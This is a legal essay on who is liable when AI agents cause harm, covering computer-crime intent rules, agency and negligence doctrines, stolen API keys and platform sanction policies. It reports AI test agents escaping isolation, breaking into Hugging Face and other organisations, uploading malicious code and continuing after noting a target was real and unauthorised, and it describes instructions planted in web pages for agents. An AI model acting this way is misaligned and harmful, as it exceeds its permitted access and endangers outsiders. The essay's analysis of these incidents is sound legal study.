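On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models escaped that isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) classes the break-in among dangerous actions "that no human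 directed". The agents involved were mostly working on the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved before the incident.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. One model uploaded harmful code to a public registry of Python software. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials it took.

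Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both operations and training, and said the models' faults included a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed a third kind of incident in August. It had deliberately given an agent internet access. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the agent created fake accounts and messaged real people to get them to run harmful code. All three organisations meant to test hacking, and none meant to harm outsiders.

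### What computer-crime law requires someone to intend

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American hacking statute. Its provisions require different levels of fault for the damage caused, but nearly all of those most relevant here require intentional access.

| Provision | State of mind it requires | Difficulty after an escaped test |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | Nobody meant the models to enter an outside system |
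| Damage by transmitting code, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | Nobody meant to damage an outsider's computer |
| Reckless damage, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage | Weak safeguards may prove recklessness, but not intentional access |
| Damage and loss, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access; no fault about the damage | The access must still be intentional |
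| Civil action, § 1030(g) | A violation of another provision | The victim must prove the same state of mind |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it disables safeguards and tests a highly capable model with a connection to outside networks. Their argument establishes recklessness about the damage, but not the intentional access that the statute also requires. Congress raised the requirement for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 so that the statute would not reach people who entered a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

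Both of the cases they rely on involved intentional access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He designed it to spread unobtrusively, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the statute required him to intend the access, not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), an owner sued after a remote software update damaged his car's systems. A federal court in Georgia held that he had adequately alleged intent, although Porsche had not wanted to damage anything. Porsche had meant to send the update to its customers' cars, just as Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers.

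OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside its own test. Suppose a company hires burglars to test the locks on its warehouse, and they break into the shop next door instead. The company intended a break-in at its own warehouse, which is lawful, and that doesn't mean it intended one at the shop. Morris is more like someone who sends burglars into every building in town, intending them to get in but trusting them not to break anything.

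A civil suit does not fill the gap. Hugging Face could probably show the $5,000 loss that most business claims require, but it would still need to prove a violation. Section 1030(g) also expressly bars claims for negligently designed software, and negligent design is the most natural description of what went wrong.

Prosecutors would have a better case if people at the company had known what was likely to happen. One OpenAI team saw agents obtain forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the intrusion. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing, and the company resumed its tests. This is useful evidence of recklessness, but weaker evidence of intent or wilful blindness, because an agent that reaches the internet has not necessarily broken into anybody's computer. The evidence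 against Anthropic is weaker still, because by its account nobody there knew about the open connection.

Prosecutors might also point to the models' reasoning. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before it continued, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs in which its reasoning identified the target as real. Such notes would be damning if an employee had written them, and the rule in *New York Central* could attribute the employee's guilty mind to the company. But that rule concerns people, and Cohen and colleagues know of no court that has decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. Lowenstein Sandler thinks that what an agent understood may help show whether the company supervised it properly, but does not settle whether anyone had the intent a statute requires.

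British law has a similar gap. A person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to secure access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that an incident like this one would qualify, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be a crime. Section 3 punishes recklessness about impairing a computer, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

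### Enforcement since July

President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but an executive order cannot change the intent that a statute requires. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the public action against OpenAI has come mostly under civil law and from politicians. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law. Fifteen states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley called the conduct of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and asked its chief executive who is liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI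 over Hugging Face breach*).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" somebody to access it. Causing access is broader than accessing a computer oneself, but LASST must still prove knowledge, so it alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST wants an injunction and no damages, and its complaint lists other intrusions, including one in May (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The allegation would be much stronger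 if anyone at OpenAI knew about the May intrusion before July. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of this difficulty when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, reported that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public safety, by knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. OpenAI meant to run the test, so Bonta does not have to show that it meant to enter Hugging Face. He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for problems that other AI companies share.

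Such a case will depend more on whether the company took reasonable precautions than on anybody's intent. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that such incidents are preventable. He suggested having the agent look for holes in its test environment beforehand, or having another AI system monitor it. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an intrusion.

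### The defence that California abolished

An owner who blames an agent for its unexpected actions may still be held responsible for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a grieving customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that suggestion.

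California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars civil defendants from defending themselves by arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", a rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The statute still allows other defences. A defendant can offer evidence about causation, such as proof that the victim would have suffered the same loss anyway. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If California law applied to Shambaugh's case, the operator could not say "the agent wrote it, so I am not responsible", but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer, and could blame the company that trained the model.

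The forbidden argument is hard to separate from the argument about foreseeability because the same facts support both. An agent's independence is no excuse in itself, but it may help to explain why the user saw no danger. Courts will have to let defendants describe what the agent did without letting them blame it. Nguyen and colleagues' study of mock jurors also suggests that telling jurors they cannot blame the machine does not ensure that they shift its share of the blame to the company.

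AB 316 also does not relieve the plaintiff of proving any part of the claim. If OpenAI replies to LASST that no employee knew about the intrusion, it is denying part of the claim, not blaming its agents. Unlike the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, the California law does not make a developer liable for what its agents do, so a plaintiff still needs some way to connect the agent's act to a person.

### Tool, employee, innocent agent or foreseeable risk

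Courts can take that connection from older law, and which comparison they choose could decide a case like Shambaugh's. The accusation of prejudice may be protected opinion, so suppose the post also contained a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation.

Treating the agent as a tool is the simplest approach. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated, reasoning that a computer follows the directions of the people who program it. On this view the operator published the attack, just as someone who schedules a post publishes it. But a tool has no state of mind, so only the operator's counts, and the operator says they had not read the post. If Shambaugh is a private individual, he could still win by proving that it was careless to let the agent publish unread posts about real people. If a court classed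 him as a public figure, he would have to prove that the operator knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and he might well lose. The reasoning in *Bockhorst* also fits this case badly, because the operator's directions did not determine most of what MJ Rathbun wrote.

Under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the superior answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. MJ Rathbun's job included blogging about its coding, and the attack was about a piece of code. An employer is not liable if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834, but an agent has no personal business to pursue. Even OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. If operators were treated like employers, they would be liable whatever they had intended,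 which is close to output-based responsibility.

But the rule makes an employer liable only for a wrong the employee committed, and defamation usually requires fault. A court could follow Ayres and Balkin and ask what a reasonable human blogger would have done, which would include checking the facts. It would also have to decide who the employer was. MJ Rathbun's operator gave it its tasks and switched between several companies' models so that none of them saw everything it was doing, which points to the operator as the employer. The employer is less obvious when a customer uses an agent that one company trained, instructed and sold.

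In criminal law, the doctrine of innocent agency covers a person who commits a crime through somebody with no guilty mind. If a man gives a child a poisoned cake to deliver, only the man is guilty of the murder. If the operator told MJ Rathbun to write lies about Shambaugh, the doctrine would treat the lies as the operator's own, at least where defamation is a crime. But the doctrine applies only if the person behind the innocent agent has a guilty mind, and in the scenario Shambaugh considers most likely, nobody had one. Telling the two scenarios apart would require the messages between the operator and the agent, and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity.

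Under the last approach, a court would ask whether setting up the agent in this way created a foreseeable risk that a reasonable person would have reduced. The evidence against the operator is fairly strong. They told the agent to publish often, gave it a file that encouraged confrontation, did not review its posts and told it not to ask. In the operator's favour, the file contained no instruction to be malicious and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shambaugh called the attack the first of its kind, which strengthens his warning to others but weakens any claim that this operator should have foreseen it. Later operators will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such an attack. The same would be true if an outsider had misled the agent, though the outsider would then share the blame.

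Foreseeable risk seems the best basis for compensation, because liability then depends on choices the operator made. A court does not have to pretend that the agent is an employee or a predictable tool. Victims would recover less often than under the employment comparison, since a careful operator owes them nothing.

All four approaches lead to the same conclusion about what happened afterwards. Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator could have read the post and taken it down. Under ordinary defamation law, someone who knows that a libel is displayed in a place they control and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable as a publisher. So even under an intent-based rule, the operator could be responsible for keeping the post online, though not for its first appearance.

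### Why vague instructions are attractive

Someone who wants a dishonest result can avoid asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how much this matters in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). In the first study, nearly 600 people took part in a task that involved reporting die rolls. Higher reports earned them more money, so they could profit by lying.

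Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. They could write explicit rules, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one. They could choose training data for the machine, some of it honest and some of it not. Or they could set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, without specifying what the machine should report.

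About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with roughly three quarters when they had to write rules and about half when they chose training data. Among those who only had to set the dial, 12 to 16 per cent were honest across the first two studies. The pattern held even when participants could choose whether to delegate.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for other people or for language models. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the human agents carried out fewer than half of the requests to cheat fully, while the models usually carried out more than half. A dishonest manager who hints to an employee risks the employee refusing or reporting it, and this check is weaker with an AI agent.

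The experiments involved small sums, and inflating a die roll is much less serious than ruining somebody's reputation. Some participants may also have seen a dial marked "profit" as permission from the experimenters. Still, the experiments expose a weakness in any rule that depends only on intent. A participant who turns a dial to profit gets much the same result as one who writes "report every one as a six," but without leaving written proof of what they wanted, so they can say they never asked for a lie. Likewise, an operator who types "respond how you want" is probably not liable under such a rule, though one who types "publish something false about Shambaugh" is. The rule gives people a reason to say less to their agents and to avoid reading what the agents produce.

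Wilful blindness applies to only the worst of the users who give an agent vague instructions, because it requires a belief that the harm is highly probable. It would be unfair to most users if courts inferred intent from vagueness. People use agents to avoid spelling everything out, and nearly everyone who writes "sort out my inbox" means no harm. It makes more sense to keep requiring intent for serious crimes, and to decide compensation claims by asking whether the user took reasonable precautions before handing over the task.

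Some of those precautions take little effort. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A ban on the specific kind of cheating, placed in the user's own request, worked best, and general appeals to ethics worked less well. MJ Rathbun's soul document included a general appeal, an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator could have added a one-sentence rule against publishing anything about a named person without approval.

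## Who answers when somebody else triggered the output?

An operator who forbids their agent to publish anything about named people still cannot stop strangers from interfering with it. A stranger can cause an AI system to produce prohibited content in three main ways. They may steal somebody's account or API key (a string of characters that lets a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense). They may plant instructions on a web page or in an email, which a user's agent later reads and follows. Or they may prompt a public bot, as X users did with Grok, and the bot's reply may appear under another person's post or from the company's own account.

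The stranger is plainly to blame in each case, but victims often cannot identify them or make them pay. Victims may therefore turn to the account holder, the deployer or the developer.

### When a stranger's wrong breaks the chain

Lawyers call the stranger's conduct an intervening act. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), a client wrote his accountant a letter that libelled two men. The accountant's partner carelessly left it in an office, where a manager read it and told the two men. They sued the client and won, and he tried to recover the money from the accountant. The House of Lords allowed him only nominal damages. Lord Sumner explained that a careless person is generally not responsible for harm that a stranger deliberately chooses to do.

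*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) illustrates an important exception. A decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while out buying wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay because theft was the very risk that made it careless to leave the door unlocked. American courts recognise the same exception.

The exception applies only if the careless person owed the victim a duty of care. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who left the key in the ignition owed no such duty to a motorcyclist whom the thief injured. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court upheld liability for leaving a two-ton truck overnight in a rough neighbourhood with its key inside. Theft was likely there, and a thief unused to driving such a heavy vehicle could easily hurt someone.

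### Stolen keys and the Microsoft lawsuit

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate sexual images of celebrities with DALL-E. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four men, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the group had stolen keys, built software to exploit them and sold access to others, who made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let the company seize a website, but neither order establishes that the allegations are true.

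Microsoft based its claims mainly on the break-in. The claims included computer hacking, bypassing copyright protections, racketeering and interference with its customers' contracts. For the copyright claim alone, it sought between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. Three of the users it sued had apparently generated nothing that broke its rules, but had allegedly used stolen access.

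The complaint treats the account holders as victims, although Microsoft later explained that some had left their keys exposed on a public platform. Microsoft revoked the keys and helped the customers improve their security. It could have tried to blame them under its standard agreement, under which a customer "is responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply". A customer could reply that this clause concerns people they let in, since the same sentence requires them to control access by their own users.

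Other account holders have been less fortunate. In February 2026, a thief used a key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run Google's Gemini models. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill reached $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* puts their normal monthly bill at about $180. The developers say Google offered no reduction, citing its "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers must secure their own part of a cloud service. Such thefts are widespread enough to have a name, LLMjacking, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

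If a thief uses an account holder's key to make an illegal image, the account holder has not committed a crime, because they neither made the image nor knew about it. A civil claim against them by the person in the image would probably fail too. Leaving a key on a public website makes theft somewhat foreseeable, because thieves search such sites automatically. But the account holder can reasonably expect the service's filters to stop a thief from making sexual images of real people.

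The theft does much less to protect the deployer. Filters exist to stop people who want forbidden pictures, and it makes no difference to the victim whether they pay for the account or steal it. If Microsoft had been careless with its filters, the thieves' bad intentions would not break the chain of causation. Microsoft could still argue that its filters were reasonable and that the thieves worked hard to get round them. OpenAI, which developed DALL-E, is further removed, because Microsoft controlled access and added its own safeguards. Its best defence would be that it trained the model carefully and supplied it to a competent deployer.

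### Text planted for an agent to read

In the stolen-key cases, the thief pretends to be the account holder. With planted text, the real account holder is using the agent, and the stranger who planted the text may never contact either of them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes such text as influencing the agent even though its source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

In the earlier example, an agent writes up a job applicant's background and includes an accusation of fraud that a rival planted. The rival is responsible for the libel because they meant the agent to repeat it. The user's position is less clear. Under the law of human agents, a principal is liable for an agent's wrong if the principal authorised the conduct or later ratified it. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests adapting this rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

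Under this rule, it matters what the planted text led the agent to do. If the agent treated a false web page as accurate and put the accusation in the file, it did the job the user gave it, but badly. If the agent followed an instruction on the page to post the accusation on the applicant's social media pages, it did something the user had never authorised. The user could still ratify the post by choosing to leave it up after learning about it.

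A user who wants a summary can't reasonably be expected to search each page for hidden instructions, but someone who lets an agent publish without review can be expected to take more care. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes basing an operator's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear the main responsibility if its system could publish damaging claims without detailed permissions or human review.

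Deployers cannot easily argue that planted instructions are unforeseeable. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks attacks of this general kind as the top risk to applications built on language models. A deployer that lets an agent read strangers' text has to guard against text written in bad faith, just as the decorator had to guard against thieves. The developer has a similar duty, because part of the weakness is the model's tendency to confuse information with instructions. But no defence stops every attack, so a successful attack does not prove that either company was careless.

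### Public bots

In March 2016, Microsoft gave a chatbot called Tay its own Twitter account. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it. A company that lets strangers prompt a bot that posts from the company's account should now expect some of them to abuse it. If it took no precautions, it should therefore still answer for the output, even though the strangers acted maliciously. The same applies if the company bought the model from another developer, because it still decided to publish the replies unchecked.

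The person whose post attracted the reply has usually done nothing wrong, and may be its victim. Yet courts sometimes hold people responsible for what strangers write under their posts. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court of Australia held that media companies were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages, even before the companies knew about the comments. In *Sanchez v France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine against a politician who had not promptly deleted hateful comments from his Facebook wall.

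Both cases concerned people who ran public pages for professional or political purposes and could remove the comments. They are poor precedents for a woman who posts a holiday photograph and then has a stranger ask a bot to undress her. On X she can hide the bot's reply from the conversation but cannot delete it. The politician's case would be more relevant to somebody who invited followers to prompt a bot under their post and left the libellous results up.

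### How payment law treats a stolen card

When a thief uses a customer's card, the bank has much the same problem as an AI service, because its records show which account was used but not who used it. American federal law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50, even if the customer was careless. The card issuer must prove that the customer authorised the payment.

European law is stricter with careless customers. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), a customer whose card is stolen can lose up to €50, but normally loses nothing if they could not have detected the theft before the payment. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence failed in their duty to protect the card. The preamble's example of gross negligence is keeping a security code beside the card where anyone can easily read it.

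A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities in writing, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a successor regulation on 29 October 2026. The successor keeps the duty to refund but gives the bank up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer, according to the law firm Freshfields.

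The most important rules for AI accounts concern proof. Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that the card was used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

An AI service could apply similar rules before it punished a customer for prohibited content.

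| European payment rule | Equivalent for a flagged AI account | Records the service would need |
|---|---|---|
| The bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and that no fault affected it | The service must prove that the request came through the account and that its own system did not add the content | Login method, device and network address; original and rewritten prompts; the system prompt in force |
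| Use of the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment | A prompt from the account does not necessarily prove that the customer wrote it | The account's usual activity; where the output went; every text an agent read, with its source |
| A fraudulent or grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss | The service can fully sanction a customer who wrote the prompt or recklessly exposed the key | When the key became public; any warnings to the customer |
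| An honest customer bears no loss if the bank did not require strong authentication | The service cannot sanction an honest customer if it accepted a key or password alone | Which security checks the service required |
| An honest customer bears no loss after reporting the theft | The service cannot sanction an honest customer for later outputs | When the customer reported the theft |

Some of Microsoft's customers might have been grossly negligent, since a key on a public website is at least as exposed as a code kept beside a card. But Microsoft might also have fallen short, because strong authentication requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, and its cloud platform, Azure, accepts an API key alone by default for most services. Microsoft recommends a more secure method for serious commercial use but does not require it. Under the European rule, the lack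 of strong authentication would protect even a grossly negligent customer, so long as they were honest.

A bank can block a stolen card at once without accusing the customer of anything. An AI service can likewise disable a key as soon as prohibited images appear and decide later whether to close the account. According to Microsoft's complaint, customers can usually explain or correct abuse before the company suspends them, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. A thief who makes thousands of sexual images with a stolen key creates that kind of abuse, so the customers most likely to have an innocent explanation could lose the chance to give it before being suspended. Whether an appeal would help them depends on the service's rules for bans.

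The comparison is weaker for planted text, because the customer did authorise the agent and the login records would show nothing unusual. This case resembles a payment that a fraudster tricks a customer into making. Europe's older rules on unauthorised payments did not cover such customers, so the new regulation adds a separate right to a refund when a fraudster poses as the customer's bank through the bank's own channels. An AI service would similarly need a rule that considers what the agent had read as well as who logged in.

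Payment law also divides a loss only between the bank and its customer. A woman shown in a sexual image is in neither position, and a rule that cleared the account holder would not compensate her.

### When "someone else did it" is only an excuse

Anyone whose account produces a prohibited image can claim that an intruder was responsible. In 2003, a British teenager, Aaron Caffrey, stood trial for an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston, and claimed that hackers had taken control of his computer. Prosecutors found no trace of the software he blamed, but he argued that it could have erased itself, and the jury acquitted him. The same year, prosecutors dropped a case against Julian Green over indecent images of children, but in his case an expert had found 11 malicious programs on his computer.

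In a criminal court, a defendant who claims that a thief used their account generally needs to point to some evidence for it, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the claim is false. A service could reasonably ask its customers for similar evidence, such as signs of a login from an unfamiliar country or a sudden jump in use. The customer should not have to prove who the thief was, because they seldom have the means to find out.

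The service can then test the explanation against its records. A claim of theft is hard to believe if the request came from the customer's usual phone, continued their conversation from that morning and led them to download the picture. Under American card law, a payment counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder received no benefit from it. An account holder who saved or shared the image would fail a similar test. Reporting a theft before the service complains is also good evidence of honesty, though many victims learn of the theft only when the service contacts them.

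The company's records can be wrong too. More than 900 people who ran British post offices were convicted after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Their contracts made them responsible for many shortfalls, and courts presumed that the computer was working properly. In 2019, the High Court found that the system had contained serious errors and that employees of its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. So in some cases somebody else could have caused the shortfall, and the accused had no access to the records that might have shown this.

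An accused customer should therefore be able to see the relevant logs, and a service that has deleted or withheld them should not benefit from their absence. This would require longer storage than some services now provide. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to its complaint, and some approved customers can turn storage off. European bank customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. Keeping every prompt for that long would create a large archive of private conversations that thieves could steal. It would be safer to keep only the sessions the service has flagged and enough earlier activity to show how the customer normally used the account. For an agent, the service would also have to save the web pages as they appeared when the agent read them, since whoever planted the text can later remove it.

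## Whom do AI services sanction when prohibited content appears?

A customer can use good logs to show that they never asked for the prohibited content, but this helps only if the service's rules take it into account. In 2021 Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, banned players whose stories contained sexual content involving minors. It now blocks such content without penalizing the player.

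### What happened to AI Dungeon's players

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In early 2021, its developer, Latitude, used a model from OpenAI. Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and OpenAI told it to act. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude recalls having to choose between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It rushed to build its own because it feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut it down.

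Latitude launched the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players beforehand. Utah Business reported that the filter reacted to the phrase "eight-year-old laptop". VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* cites a player who said the game had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. When the same player played a mother, the character could not hug her children goodbye before work. If a flag looked correct, Latitude's staff might then read the player's other private stories for signs of prohibited use.

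Even a correct flag did not show whether the player or the model had written the offending text. The Utah Business reporter started a first game as a princess saving her kingdom, and the story soon turned extremely graphic. The reporter noted that most of the game's sexual content came from the model. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes players who saw the model produce unprompted sexual scenes.

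The problem came partly from the training data. Players discovered unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to its game. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, but the problem continued because OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. Latitude has since admitted that some players lost their accounts "for content they didn't write".

The game's design made this mistake easy. The model writes each passage by continuing the story so far, so a sentence it adds in one turn becomes part of its input in the next. A filter that checks the input will attribute the model's text to the player unless the service records who wrote each sentence. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's case study complained that the game had banned players for sending the model's own words back to it. One comment proves little, but this one is consistent with Latitude's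 admission.

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that set off OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models, which was slower but let the player continue. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes its present system, the "Walls Approach", in which the game generates several possible continuations and shows the player one that passes the filter. If it cannot produce an acceptable one, the player sees an error message. The player faces no penalty, and no employee looks at the story. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* still apply to anything a player publishes.

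The 2021 system let Latitude find players who deliberately and repeatedly sought this material. But it treated the whole story as the player's work, and checking what a player had meant involved reading more of their private writing. One player told VICE that they used the game to cope with having been sexually assaulted as a child.

Under the Walls Approach, a player who is mistakenly flagged loses a sentence or two. But someone who tries every day to obtain such scenes only gets blocked replies, and Latitude never finds out who they are. That is easier to accept for invented text than for pictures of real children. Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it has also changed its main AI suppliers and its filters since 2021, so ending the bans may have contributed little to the improvement.

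### What the large services punish

The pressure that led Latitude to ban players still exists. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company notifies developers whose users try to generate child abuse material, and bans developers who fail to stop a persistent pattern of such attempts. This gives developers good reason to ban users they are unsure about.

The five large companies below describe their sanctions in different terms.

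| Company | Request | Output | Pattern of conduct | Purpose | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An attempt to make child abuse material brings a ban | Can bring a warning | Continued violations can bring a ban | Implied by "attempts" | User can explain the context |
| Anthropic | Can bring a warning | Not a stated ground for a warning | Repeated violations can bring a ban | No stated test | User can fill in a form |
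| Google | Covers "attempting to generate" | Can lead to human review of business customers | Repeated violations can restrict the account | Some exceptions; may ask business customers about their use | User can appeal, at most twice in child abuse cases |
| Meta | Rules concern posts | Counts once the user posts it | Strikes lead to restrictions, then a ban | No stated test | Available to some users |
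| xAI | Covers "attempting to generate" illegal content | User is responsible for it | Not required | No stated test | User can send an email |

OpenAI promises to ban and report anyone who "attempts to generate or upload" child abuse material. In ordinary English, "attempt" implies intent, so this rule should not apply to a user who asks for a picture of a family on a beach and receives illegal material. But OpenAI also states that its child safety team reports every instance of such material and immediately bans the associated accounts, which arguably covers illegal images that the user did not request.

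For other violations, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists "prompts or outputs" as possible grounds for a warning, and further violations can lead to a permanent ban. A user could therefore receive a warning for something the model added. The page advises users to write clear prompts that comply with the rules, which would not help someone who had already done so. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a reporter who repeated Weatherbed's experiment on an OpenAI product could break the rules despite good motives, even if the safeguards worked.

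Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For businesses that use its models through an API, the warnings depend on how much prohibited activity there is across the whole account. This protects a business from a warning over one odd request, but the business can still be warned over what its customers type.

Google comes closest to asking about purpose. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes misuse mostly as "attempting to generate" forbidden content and reserves account restrictions for repeated violations. *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work. Under the *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API, an employee may review a prompt or output that the filters have flagged, and Google may write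 to the customer "to understand your use case". Google describes closing the account as a last resort. An innocent customer could use this exchange to explain that the model added the content.

Meta sanctions people for what they post on Facebook and Instagram. Most violations earn strikes, but posting child sexual exploitation content even once can end an account, according to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025). The BBC reported that Meta's definition of that content includes AI-generated images with a human likeness. Someone who generated 50 holiday pictures and posted them all without looking closely could lose the account if one of them met that definition.

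xAI places the most responsibility on the user. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which carry xAI's new name, users are responsible for what Grok produces and for "Agentic Actions", which include browsing the web, running code and sending messages. One sentence makes users responsible for all such actions, while another has them accept liability for those they "direct". A user whose agent did something unexpected would rely on the second. The same terms warn that outputs may be offensive or objectionable, so the company expects some unbidden output and still assigns it to the user. It can suspend an account without notice if it determines "at our sole discretion" that the user broke the rules.

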